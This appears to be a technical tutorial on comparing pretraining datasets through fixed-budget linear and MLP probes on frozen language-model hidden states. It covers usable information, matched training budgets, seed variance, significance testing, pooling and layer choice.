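# Comparing training datasets with a fixed-budget MLP probe on frozen hidden states

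## What the comparison measures

Probing tests what information a neural network makes available in its internal states. A researcher records the numbers the network computes between input and output, trains a small separate classifier to predict a label from them, and measures the classifier's accuracy. To compare two training datasets, the researcher trains the same kind of network on each, fits the same kind of classifier to both networks, and uses the difference in accuracy as a measure of how the datasets affected the information each network makes available.

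Such comparisons matter because large models are trained on broad collections of data and then used for tasks that nobody specified during training. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (*From Entropy to Epiplexity*, 2026) argue that success on those tasks often depends more on the training data than on the model's architecture, and that existing theory gives little guidance for choosing that data.

### Two models and one task

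A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns by predicting the next token. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives the actual next token a higher probability. Pretraining is the first, general stage of this training, and the text it uses is the pretraining dataset.

Suppose an experimenter pretrains two models of the same design, one on newspaper articles and the other on online forum messages. To find out which model learned more about sentiment from its training text, the experimenter collects film reviews labeled "positive" or "negative".

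Each layer of a model computes a vector (a list of numbers), called a hidden state, for every token in a review. The hidden state at the last token can reflect everything that came before it. The experimenter freezes both models, meaning their weights no longer change, and uses them only to turn reviews into hidden states. A pretrained model used this way is called the backbone.

The probe is the small classifier that predicts the label from the hidden state. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates for each class and picks the class with the highest sum. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) probe has one or more hidden layers of its own and a nonlinearity, so it can compute functions that a linear probe cannot. The probe budget consists of the probe's size, its number of labelled examples, and the training steps and tuning that the experimenter allows it.

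Testing the probe requires labelled reviews that it did not train on. The held-out split contains film reviews from the same source as the probe's training examples. The out-of-distribution (OOD) split differs from those examples in some stated way. Here it might contain restaurant reviews, which also express approval or disapproval but use different vocabulary.

### The procedure

The whole comparison takes five steps:

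1. Pretrain one copy of the same architecture on each dataset, with the same pretraining budget.
2. Freeze both backbones.
3. Run the labelled examples through each backbone and save the hidden state at a chosen layer and token position.
4. Train one probe on each backbone's hidden states, with the same probe budget.
5. Measure both probes' accuracy on the same held-out split and the same OOD split.

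*A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (Li, 2026) follows this outline with a four-layer language model and two synthetic datasets. Li trained the model on each dataset for twelve epochs, then applied an MLP probe with one hidden layer of 256 units to its frozen hidden states.

The difference in accuracy reflects the datasets only if the backbone architecture, pretraining budget, probe budget and test examples are the same. A deeper or wider backbone may expose more information to the probe regardless of its training data, and a backbone trained for longer can get more out of the same text. Extra labels or a larger probe would raise accuracy without any improvement in the backbone, which is Li's reason for fixing the probe budget. If the test examples differed, one dataset could score higher just because its test was easier.

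### Origins

Probing began with word embeddings, which assign a single fixed vector to each word. Köhn (2015), in *What’s in an Embedding?*, trained a linear classifier to predict part of speech, case, gender, number and tense from such vectors across seven languages. Köhn compared its accuracy with that of always guessing the most frequent class, and with an approximate upper limit for any predictor that sees a word without its context. The study kept the classifier the same and varied the embedding algorithm, much as a dataset comparison keeps the probe the same and varies the dataset. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached linear classifiers to the layers of image-recognition networks and called them probes. They compared probes to thermometers and made sure that the measurement never influenced the model, which freezing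 also ensures. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), probing produced a wide range of findings between 2016 and 2019. When Belinkov (2021) reviewed the method in *Probing Classifiers*, researchers were treating high accuracy as evidence of a representation's "quality", "readability" or "extractability", often without defining these terms.

### Present, extractable, used

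Part of that confusion comes from treating claims of different strength as the same claim. If a probe classifies the film reviews by sentiment with 90 per cent accuracy, then the hidden state contains information about sentiment, meaning that some function, however complicated, could recover the label better than chance. The result also supports a narrower and more useful claim, that this kind of probe can extract the information with this many labelled examples. It does not show that the model uses the information, meaning that removing sentiment from the hidden state would change the model's output.

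A probe can extract a pattern that the model's later layers don't use, because the experimenter trains the probe separately, on labels that the model never saw. In one experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe recovered the right answer with an accuracy of 0.739 on trials where the model had answered wrongly.

A dataset comparison therefore measures how much information the probe can extract from the hidden states within its fixed budget. The amount of information present in those states can be stated exactly without reference to any probe, but it doesn't help rank the two backbones.

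### Why presence cannot rank the backbones

The standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another is Shannon's mutual information. Write $X$ for the review, $Y$ for its label and $Z$ for the hidden state. Then

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the label, the uncertainty before anyone reads the review, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half the reviews are positive and half negative, $H(Y)$ is one bit.

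A frozen backbone computes the hidden state from the review and from nothing else, so $Z = \varphi(X)$ for some fixed function $\varphi$. The data processing inequality then gives

$$I(Z;Y) \le I(X;Y).$$

Anyone who has the review can compute the hidden state from it, and so can do anything the hidden state allows. By this measure, no model's hidden states are more informative than the input text, so a backbone that returns the text unchanged would score at least as well as any other.

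In practice the two sides are equal. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, showed that if no two sentences share the same hidden states, then those states carry exactly as much information about a label as the sentences do. They took the condition as a mild assumption. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved it for the standard design of language model: with probability one, different inputs lead to different hidden states at the last token. The result holds for a model with random weights and continues to hold after any finite number of gradient-descent steps. They also compared about five billion pairs of inputs on existing models and found no two with the same state. For the news backbone and the forum backbone this means

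$$I(Z_{\text{news}};Y) = I(X;Y) = I(Z_{\text{forum}};Y),$$

and a third backbone that had never trained at all would tie with both. It also means that a probe's failure is no evidence that the information is missing.

Mutual information measures what an observer with unlimited computing power could find out, but a probe has limited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a message and its encrypted form under RSA, whose encryption key is public. With unlimited computation, an observer could work out either text from the other, so both have the same mutual information with anything one might want to predict, such as the message's topic. Yet a person can name the topic of the plain text at a glance and can do almost nothing with the encrypted text.

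Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from this. Pimentel and colleagues kept mutual information as the definition of what probing estimates, and concluded that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language but none about the hidden states. They called for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction instead. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, concluded that mutual information was the wrong target, because a backbone is useful when it makes a label easier to predict. The second position is the workable one for comparing datasets, because every comparison is a tie under the first.

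### Usable information

Xu and colleagues supply the missing definition. They fix a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the observer may use, which they call a predictive family. All linear probes on a hidden state form one such family, and all MLP probes of a given size form another. The uncertainty that remains after reading $Z$ is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can reach:

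$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[z](y)\right].$$

Here $f[z](y)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ gives to the correct label $y$ after reading the hidden state $z$. Usable information, or in their terms predictive $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the amount by which reading the hidden state lowers that loss:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z).$$

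The symbol $\varnothing$ means that there is no hidden state to read. The definition also requires that the family $\mathcal{V}$ let a predictor ignore its input, so usable information is never negative. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information.

Suppose the labels are balanced, so guessing gives a loss of one bit per review, and the best linear probe reduces this to 0.7 bits on the news backbone and 0.4 bits on the forum backbone. The information usable by linear probes is then 0.3 bits for the news backbone and 0.6 bits for the forum backbone, even though the mutual information is the same for both.

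Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. For example, suppose four reviews are equally common: "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad". Let $a$ be 1 if the adjective is "good" and 0 if it is "bad", and let $b$ be 1 if "not" is present and 0 otherwise. A review is positive when exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is 1. A linear probe that reads only $a$ and $b$ cannot get its average loss below one bit, the loss from always predicting 50%, so its usable information is zero. If the backbone also computes the product $c = ab$, the label equals $a + b - 2c$, a weighted sum, and the linear probe's usable information rises to one bit. The product adds no information about the review, since it is computed from $a$ and $b$. An MLP probe gains nothing from $c$ because it can compute the product itself.

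A backbone will compute something like $c$ if doing so helped it predict its pretraining text, and this may help more on one dataset than on another. Alain and Bengio measured the cumulative effect of such computations in ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. A linear probe picked the wrong class 99 per cent of the time from the raw input, but only 31 per cent of the time from the output of the last of the network's sixteen blocks. The error fell even though, by the data processing inequality, the blocks cannot have added information about the class.

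A probe's accuracy is related to this quantity but not identical to it. Hewitt and colleagues show that a probe's average cross-entropy loss on test examples estimates the remaining uncertainty $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z)$. Accuracy is coarser because it depends only on which class gets the highest probability. In the example of the four reviews, a linear probe on $a$ and $b$ can classify any three of the four correctly. It then gives the wrong label on the fourth a higher probability than the right label on any of the other three, and its average loss is higher than that of guessing.

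The formula also leaves out the number of labelled examples. It assumes the best probe in the family, which an experimenter with a few thousand labels may not find. Xu and colleagues give a bound on the resulting error that, for typical families, shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, and is larger for more complex families. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, make the labelled data part of the definition. Their measure is the information a learner can extract after seeing a given set of examples, and it approaches usable information only as the number of examples grows without limit. They found that high-dimensional hidden states can hurt when there are very few labels, because the learner overfits.

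The number of labels can determine which representation scores higher. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) constructs a case in which the label depends on whether certain positions in a string of $d$ bits contain an odd number of ones. One representation is a noisy copy of the label, wrong at a fixed rate, which gives decent accuracy immediately but never improves. The other is the raw string, which is useless at first. With somewhat more than $d$ examples, a learner can solve for the relevant positions and make almost no mistakes, so the string overtakes the noisy copy.

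Belinkov writes a probing score as a function of the probe, the model, the dataset the model trained on, and the labelled dataset for the probe. In a dataset comparison, only the pretraining dataset and the backbone's resulting weights change. "Forum text teaches more about sentiment than news text" is therefore shorthand for saying that, for one architecture and one amount of pretraining, a probe of one size with a certain set of labelled reviews predicted sentiment better from the forum-text backbone than from the news-text backbone. The order could reverse with a different probe or a different number of labels.

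## Training models that differ only in their dataset

Some of the training settings that the news and forum backbones must share are easy to keep equal, but others conflict. If one dataset is larger than the other, the two backbones can't both process the same total number of tokens and make the same number of passes over their data, so the experimenter has to choose which to keep equal. Chance also makes backbones differ slightly, even when they are trained on identical text.

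### What to match

The architecture is the simplest factor to match. Both backbones need the same number of layers, the same width (the number of coordinates in a hidden state) and the same context length (the number of tokens the model processes at once). A wider backbone gives the probe more inputs and therefore more weights, so a mismatch in width also changes the probe budget.

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, and developers usually fit it to a sample of text. One fitted to news articles would break forum slang into many small pieces, so the forum backbone would be trained on less text for the same number of tokens. If each backbone had its own tokenizer, their losses per token would not be comparable. The usual solution is to fit one tokenizer to a mixture of both datasets.

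At each training step, the model processes a batch of text and adjusts its weights once, so the total number of tokens it processes is the number of steps times the batch size times the context length. If the news dataset has 100 million tokens and the forum dataset has 20 million, a budget of 200 million tokens means two passes over the news and ten over the forum messages. Cutting the news dataset to 20 million tokens makes both the token budget and the number of passes equal, but the experiment then compares equal-sized samples rather than the datasets as they exist.

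Using the same learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, does not guarantee a fair comparison between datasets. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small GPT-2 model on DCLM, a dataset of web text, and on a version of DCLM with stricter removal of duplicates. At the lower of two similar learning rates, the original gave better validation loss (the prediction loss on text kept out of training) and better accuracy on five benchmarks. At the slightly higher rate, the stricter version did better on both measures.

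They explain the reversal with a single training step. Let $\eta$ be the learning rate, $\ell$ the loss on the pretraining data, $\ell_{\text{val}}$ the validation loss and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of $\ell_{\text{val}}$. One step changes the validation loss by approximately

$$-\eta\, \nabla \ell_{\text{val}} \cdot \nabla \ell + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, \nabla \ell^{T} H\, \nabla \ell .$$

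When $\eta$ is tiny, the first term determines which dataset looks better. The second term grows with $\eta^2$, and at ordinary learning rates it can outweigh the first and change the ranking.

Wang and colleagues conclude that experimenters should judge each dataset at the settings that suit it best. A probe comparison could do this by tuning the learning rate separately for each dataset with the same number of trials, or it could be repeated at two or three rates, reporting whether the datasets keep the same order. They also suggest using a very small learning rate for every dataset, which takes less compute. This ranked 23 datasets in nearly the same order as larger, fully tuned models did. However, those rankings were based on validation loss, and the method may not work for probes because a backbone that has barely moved from its random starting weights may have little for a probe to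 find.

Finally, the experimenter must choose which checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights, to probe. Later checkpoints are not always better. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) tracked language models of five sizes through training and found that benchmark accuracy fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 in all but the largest. The experimenter should fix the selection rule, such as the final checkpoint or the one with the lowest validation loss, before seeing any probe scores. Choosing each backbone's best checkpoint by test accuracy would favour the run that saved more checkpoints.

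### Equal tokens, equal steps or equal loss

Matching the number of training tokens compares what models learn from equal amounts of each dataset. For a fixed architecture, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so this is the natural rule for someone deciding which dataset to use with a given compute budget.

Matching steps gives both backbones the same number of weight updates. If batch sizes are equal and every sequence is full, it also matches tokens. But if each short forum message gets its own padded sequence, the forum backbone gets the same number of updates from much less text. The comparison then measures learning per update, which is rarely what someone choosing between datasets wants to know. Joining short texts end to end until each sequence is full removes the problem.

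A third option is to stop each backbone when it reaches the same loss on the same validation text. This tests whether two equally good language models differ in how much they expose about sentiment. It rules out the explanation that the forum backbone is simply better at predicting text, but if forum text helps by making a better language model, matching the loss also removes the effect under study. The stopping point depends on the validation text, so if that text were news articles, the news backbone would reach the target early and stop. Backbones with equal loss may still be at different stages of learning. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* that the loss tends to level off while performance on particular tasks is still changing.

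Equal tokens is the best default for comparing datasets, with each backbone's validation loss reported alongside its probe accuracy.

### The same facts in different words

Backbones trained on two datasets with exactly the same facts can give very different probe results. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this in *Physics of Language Models* using biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a unique full name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and the employer's city. In the basic dataset, each person has one biography of six sentences, always in the same order, and the full name appears only at the start. Other versions add biographies with different wording, shuffle the sentences, or repeat the full name in every sentence.

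The models trained on this family of datasets were all 12-layer GPT-2 models, each trained for 80,000 steps on short biographies joined into sequences of 512 tokens. Training made about 540 passes over the basic dataset, or about 108 over a dataset with five biographies per person, so each person's facts appeared equally often in both cases. By the end of training, the models predicted the attributes in the biographies with well over 99 per cent accuracy, so the datasets were equally good as measured by recall of the training text.

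To find out where the models encoded the facts, Allen-Zhu and Li fed biographies to the pretrained models and trained linear classifiers on the last layer's hidden states. They probed six positions, each just before one of the attributes first appears. At the first position, the model has processed the name but none of the attributes. With the basic dataset, the employer probe's accuracy stayed at around 2 per cent until the token right before the employer's name, then jumped to nearly 100. The model could complete the biography only with the help of the preceding sentences. With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the probes for all six attributes were close to 100 per cent accurate from the first position.

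To test whether the models could use the facts, they then fine-tuned each one on questions and answers about half of the people and asked it the same questions about the other half. Accuracy was 9.7 per cent with the basic dataset and 96.6 per cent with five reworded, shuffled biographies. The table shows these results alongside the probe's accuracy at predicting the first token of the birth city from the first position, where always guessing the most common answer would score 2.5 per cent.

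| Biographies per person | Probe accuracy, birth city | Question answering, all attributes |
|---|---|---|
| One, fixed order | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| One, shuffled | 19.2% | 4.4% |
| Five, reworded, fixed order | 44.6% | 41% |
| Five, same sentences shuffled | 58.0% | 70% |
| Five, reworded and shuffled | 100% | 96.6% |

The two measures mostly rise together, but shuffling the single biography raised the probe's accuracy and lowered question-answering accuracy. Repeating the full name in every sentence of the single biography raised the probe's accuracy for birth city from 5.9 to 52.1 per cent, without adding any biographies.

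Because every name is unique, information about the person's birth city is present in the hidden state, in Shannon's sense, as soon as the model has read the name. But a probe trained on other people can recover the city only if the backbone has already computed something that indicates it.

For a second set of probes, the model's input was only a name. The accuracy of these probes closely followed question-answering accuracy across the datasets.

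In both sets of probes, Allen-Zhu and Li froze the transformer layers but trained an adjustment to the embedding layer, which turns tokens into the vectors that the first layer reads. The probes on biographies used a rank-2 adjustment, the product of two thin matrices with about 102,000 trainable weights in total. The name-only probes used a rank-16 adjustment with about 816,000 weights, four times as many as a linear classifier for the 263 possible employers. Both kinds of probe also had a trainable normalisation layer before the classifier. The embedding adjustment passes through all twelve frozen layers and changes the hidden states, so these probes, which Allen-Zhu and Li call "nearly linear", can do more than a linear probe on fixed states.

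The low-rank adjustment does not explain the contrast between datasets, because every backbone was allowed the same amount and the probes still failed on the basic backbone. Raising the rank from 2 to 4, or from 16 to 64, made little difference, and adding small adjustments to the attention layers did not significantly improve accuracy. The results do not show how high the scores would be with no adjustment at all.

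Other studies use the word "frozen" even more loosely. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) trains the entire token embedding matrix in its "frozen linear probe", on the grounds that the input format relies on a special token to separate the question from the sentence. It also argues, fairly, that an embedding layer gives a word the same vector in every position, so only the frozen layers can distinguish "the dog bit the child" from "the child bit the dog". Still, scores from such a probe are not comparable with scores from a fully frozen backbone.

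### Corpus size and corpus content

In an earlier study, *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) varied the amount of text instead of its wording. They applied MLP probes to frozen RoBERTa models, which learn by filling in hidden words. The models had trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion words from Wikipedia and self-published books. The comparison also included a public model trained on about 30 billion words and three untrained models.

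On most of the ten probing tasks, which cover grammar and meaning, nearly all the improvement came before 100 million words. Zhang and colleagues estimated from a fitted curve that fewer than 20 million words were enough for 90 per cent of the attainable gain in the overall score. The exception was a task that requires common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, where scores rose substantially only between 1 billion and 30 billion words. When they fine-tuned the models on language-understanding tasks, scores on most of those tasks also rose fastest beyond 1 billion words. A part-of-speech probe would therefore have shown little difference between datasets that differ greatly in their value for other purposes.

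These models differ in more than their data. *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) produced them earlier by searching for good settings at each corpus size. The selected 1-million-word models have 45 million parameters, while the others have 125 million. The longest training run could process about 25 times as many sequences as the shortest. Zhang and colleagues then chose the probe's batch size and learning rate separately for each corpus size, from five random combinations. The resulting curve compares the best settings found for each amount of text, but its lowest point reflects a smaller backbone as well as less text. The search also kept only the three models with the lowest validation loss, out of 25 trained at each of the smaller sizes and 10 at the largest. These selected models probably resemble each other more than three ordinary runs would, so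 their spread is a poor measure of chance variation.

The stopping rule may also matter. These runs ended when validation loss stopped improving. Zhang and colleagues contrast them with work by Raffel and colleagues, who trained every model on 34 billion tokens in total, repeating the text as needed. Raffel and colleagues found that about 500 million words did roughly as well on later tasks as 34 billion. The two projects also used different architectures, so the stopping rule is only one possible explanation for the different results.

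Both of these older studies used models that are small by current standards. Researchers still use probing to compare corpora, again mostly with small models. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni (2025), in *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations*, pretrained BERT models, close relatives of RoBERTa, on seven specialised corpora such as film reviews, tweets and medical abstracts. They compared these with a BERT model pretrained on books and Wikipedia, using linear probes trained on 100 to 1,000 labelled examples. When the specialised corpus matched the task, the model pretrained on it usually had hidden states about as good as the general model's. The main exception was a corpus of short questions, which had only 56,000 words.

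The largest specialised corpus had 100 million words, against 3.3 billion for the general one. This disadvantage makes the specialised corpora's good results more impressive, but the difference in size prevents any conclusion about which kind of text improves a model more per token. The amount of training also mattered, since the specialised models caught up with the general one only after enough steps.

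Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni also continued pretraining the general model on each specialised corpus. This helped on some tasks and hurt on others. The gain in probe score correlated at 0.74 with the share of the task's words and short phrases that also occurred in the specialised corpus. Probe scores in such a comparison may therefore partly reflect vocabulary overlap between the pretraining text and the labelled examples.

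### Noise from test items and noise from training runs

Suppose the news and forum backbones differ only in their training dataset, and their probes score 80 and 82 per cent on 5,000 held-out reviews. Chance could have produced this gap in two ways.

The reviews are a sample, and another sample would give slightly different scores. For accuracy $a$ on $n$ independent test items, the standard error is

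$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

At 80 per cent accuracy on 5,000 reviews, the standard error is 0.57 percentage points, so a 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 1.1 points to either side. Four times as many reviews would halve the width of the interval.

The backbones are also a sample. A number called the seed determines a training run's random initial weights and the random order of its text, so another seed would have produced a different backbone from the same dataset. Using more test reviews measures the two backbones more precisely, but finding out how backbones from other seeds would perform requires more pretraining runs.

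van der Wal and colleagues measured how much runs vary. They trained models at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds each, and added the one existing run per size to make fifty. All fifty used the same collection of English text. Average accuracy was generally consistent between seeds. Linear probes for seven linguistic tasks, including sentiment, also gave a reassuring picture, with token representations that remained similar from seed to seed.

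Two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers whose training loss spiked and whose accuracy dropped. An experimenter who trained only one model per dataset and happened to get such a run would wrongly blame the dataset. Models with similar accuracy also often disagreed on individual questions. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), settled at about 0.5.

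### Testing the difference

Since both probes classify the same reviews, the comparison can be made review by review. Suppose that the 5,000 reviews divide like this:

| | Forum probe right | Forum probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **News probe right** | 3,600 | 400 |
| **News probe wrong** | 500 | 500 |

The 4,100 reviews on which both probes were right or both were wrong contribute nothing to the gap. McNemar's test uses only the other 900. If the probes were equally accurate, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other, and the statistic

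$$\chi^2 = \frac{(500-400)^2}{500+400} \approx 11.1$$

would exceed 3.84 only about 5 per cent of the time. A value of 11.1 would occur less than once in a thousand. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, recommend this test for comparing probes. Their formula has proportions where this one has counts, so anyone using it must multiply the result by the number of test items.

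Zhu and colleagues also show how to check whether a test set is large enough. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference, and researchers commonly aim for at least 0.8. To estimate power, they drew many random samples from the test results of a pilot study, ran McNemar's test on each, and counted how often it was significant. When they compared hidden states from BERT with GloVe word embeddings on predicting the tense of a sentence, 1,024 test items were too few to detect the difference reliably, but 4,096 were enough. When they compared BERT with a deliberately damaged copy of itself on another task, where the gap was about 13 points, 256 items were enough. In the example of the reviews, a standard approximation gives about 3,500 items for a gap of 2 points with 18 per cent disagreement, and about 14,000 for a gap of 1 point with the same disagreement.

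Zhu and colleagues' recommendations for the number of *training* examples are unreliable because the calculation behind them contains a counting error. The calculation uses a bound on how far the trained probe's accuracy can fall below the best possible, and this bound depends on the number of possible probes. For a probe with $D+1$ weights of 32 bits each, they count $2^{32} \times (D+1)$ possibilities. The correct number is $2^{32(D+1)}$, since each weight can independently take any of $2^{32}$ values. In their example, with 4,096 coordinates and 65,536 training examples, the published bound is 0.039. The correct count gives about 1.67, which is uninformative because two accuracies can never differ by more than 1.

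McNemar's test applies only to the two trained backbones. A significant result means that their probes would probably also differ in accuracy on new reviews from the same source, but not that forum text would again give higher accuracy if the backbones were retrained with new seeds. Given enough reviews, even two backbones trained on the *same* dataset with different seeds could give a significant result, because their accuracies would differ slightly.

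A claim about the datasets needs several runs of each. With $k$ runs per dataset, an average gap $\bar{d}$, and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ between the runs, a 95 per cent confidence interval is

$$\bar{d} \pm t\,\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{k}},$$

where $t$ comes from Student's distribution with $2k-2$ degrees of freedom (assuming similar variation on both sides). Suppose the average gap is 2 points and the runs on each dataset have a standard deviation of 1 point:

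| Runs per dataset | 95% interval for the gap, in points |
|---|---|
| 2 | −2.3 to 6.3 |
| 3 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| 5 | 0.5 to 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.1 to 2.9 |

With one run per dataset there is no interval at all, because nothing in the data shows how much runs vary.

Two runs are hardly better than one. *EEGDash Corpus* (2026) retrained an existing model on a public collection of EEG recordings, which track electrical activity in the brain, and compared it with the released version by linear probing on seven tasks. Two seeds of the retrained model scored 0.324 and 0.337 on average, against 0.333 for the released model and 0.200 for an untrained one. The paper correctly notes that the gap of 0.002 between the retrained and released models lies within the spread of the two seeds. But with only two runs, a 95 per cent interval for the retrained model's mean score extends from about 0.25 to 0.41. The retrained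 model is clearly better than an untrained one, but it could still be several hundredths better or worse than the released model.

Refitting the probe on the same backbone captures only the variation in the probe's own training, so it does not count as another run. That variation can be large enough to need averaging out. On one of the seven EEG tasks, the retrained model scored 0.423 and the released model 0.529, but scores from repeated fits on either model had a standard deviation between 0.18 and 0.28.

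## Extracting hidden states and fitting the probe

Once both backbones are frozen, the experimenter divides the labelled film reviews into three splits. The probe learns from the training split, the experimenter uses the validation split to choose between layers and settings, and the held-out split stays untouched until the final measurement. Both backbones get the same division of reviews. In outline:

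```
for backbone in [news, forum]:
    run the backbone once on every review; save one vector per layer
    for layer in candidate_layers:
        mean, sd = statistics of the training vectors at this layer
        standardise every vector at this layer with mean and sd
        for setting in settings:
            probe = fit(training vectors, training labels, setting)
            record the probe's loss on the validation vectors
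    keep the probe with the lowest validation loss
    measure its accuracy once on the held-out split and the OOD split
```

### Token positions and pooling

A review of 200 tokens produces 200 hidden states at each layer, but the probe takes a single vector. A common choice is the state at the last token, the only one that can reflect the whole review. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) used the last token of a programming task to predict whether the code the model was about to write would pass its tests. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026), which studied how typing errors affect probes for malicious prompts, used the last token of the user's message.

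The alternative is pooling, which combines the states at several positions. Mean pooling averages them, so the result depends less on any one token, but information that appears at only a few positions gets diluted. The research group EleutherAI compared mean pooling with using the last token's state on two collections of classification datasets. Accuracy was generally higher with mean pooling on one and with the last token on the other.

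Attention pooling learns which positions matter. In its simplest form, the probe has a trainable vector $q$ that gives each position $t$ a weight:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q \cdot z_t)}{\sum_s \exp(q \cdot z_s)}, \qquad \bar{z} = \sum_t \alpha_t z_t .$$

The classifier then takes $\bar{z}$ as input. EleutherAI's version uses several such vectors, called heads, with a separate classifier for each and a learned bias toward positions near the start or end of the text. With eight heads, 4,096 coordinates and two classes, it has 98,312 weights, about twelve times as many as a linear probe on one vector. Those weights count toward the probe budget, so a comparison that uses attention pooling for one backbone must use it for the other.

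The extra weights do not always help. EleutherAI's eight-head probe mostly outperformed mean pooling on the first collection, but on the second it was not clearly better than using the last token. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) tried attention pooling on two EEG models with three benchmarks each, and it scored lower than mean pooling in all six cases.

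The pooling rule could also favour one dataset. A backbone trained on short forum messages might store more information about the whole text in the final token's hidden state than one trained on long articles. The experimenter should fix the rule in advance or choose it on the validation split with the other settings.

### Storing and standardising the vectors

Because the backbone is frozen, it needs to process each review only once, and the experimenter can then fit hundreds of probes on the saved states. Saving the last token's state at every layer takes about 2.6 gigabytes for 10,000 reviews, given 32 layers of 4,096 coordinates and two bytes per number. Attention pooling needs the state at every token, which takes 200 times as much space for reviews of 200 tokens.

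Some coordinates of a hidden state vary far more than others. Standardising puts them on the same scale by subtracting the mean $\mu_j$ of each coordinate $j$ and dividing by its standard deviation $s_j$:

$$\tilde{z}_j = \frac{z_j - \mu_j}{s_j}.$$

The mean and standard deviation $s_j$ of each coordinate $j$ come from the training split alone, separately for each backbone and layer. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) does this and applies the same statistics to the validation and test data. It also sets $s_j$ to one for any coordinate that never varies, to avoid dividing by zero.

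Including the held-out reviews in these statistics would let those reviews influence the probe before the test. Standardising the OOD restaurant reviews with their own mean would also cancel part of the shift between film and restaurant reviews, so the test would measure how well the probe works after adapting to the new data.

### The two probes

Let $d$ be the number of coordinates in the hidden state and $K$ the number of classes. The linear probe computes a score for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and divides by their sum:

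$$p = \operatorname{softmax}(W\tilde{z} + b).$$

The matrix $W$ has $K \times d$ weights and the vector $b$ has $K$, so the probe has $K(d+1)$ parameters. With a 4,096-dimensional state and two classes, it has $2 \times 4{,}097 = 8{,}194$ parameters.

An MLP probe with one hidden layer of $m$ units first computes $m$ weighted sums and sets the negative ones to zero, an operation called ReLU:

$$h = \operatorname{ReLU}(W_1\tilde{z} + b_1), \qquad p = \operatorname{softmax}(W_2 h + b_2).$$

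It has $m(d+1) + K(m+1)$ parameters. With 256 hidden units, this comes to $256 \times 4{,}097 + 2 \times 257 = 1{,}049{,}346$, or 128 times as many as the linear probe. (The number of hidden units is a choice about the probe's capacity.)

For two classes, many programs fit one score instead of two, which halves the linear probe to 4,097 parameters without changing what it can compute.

Both probes learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss on the $n$ training examples, usually with a penalty on large weights:

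$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i(y_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert W \rVert^2 .$$

Here $p_i(y_i)$ is the probability the probe gives to the correct label of example $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the L2 regularisation penalty. For the MLP probe, the penalty covers both weight matrices.

For the linear probe, this loss is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. A standard solver such as L-BFGS can run until the loss stops falling, which means the learning rate and number of steps don't matter. *Diverse Imagenet Models Transfer Better* (2022) fits its linear probes this way and tunes only the penalty strength, choosing from 45 values on a validation set. The MLP probe's loss is not convex, so its result can depend on the learning rate, the number of steps and the random starting weights.

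### Which layer to probe

The best layer for a task may differ between two backbones of the same design. Di Cicco found that probe performance peaked slightly before the final layer, and suggests that the last layers lose general information as they specialise in predicting the next token. If so, the information left in the final layer would depend on the pretraining text. Sentiment might help predict the next word more often in forum messages than in news articles, and the forum backbone would then retain it into later layers than the news backbone.

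Direct evidence about datasets is scarce, but the useful layers differ between models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes to detect lies in four language models, averaging the hidden states over each reply at six depths. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output in Llama and Qwen, while layers further from the output continued to help in Mistral. These models also differ in architecture and size, so which layers help may be unrelated to their training data.

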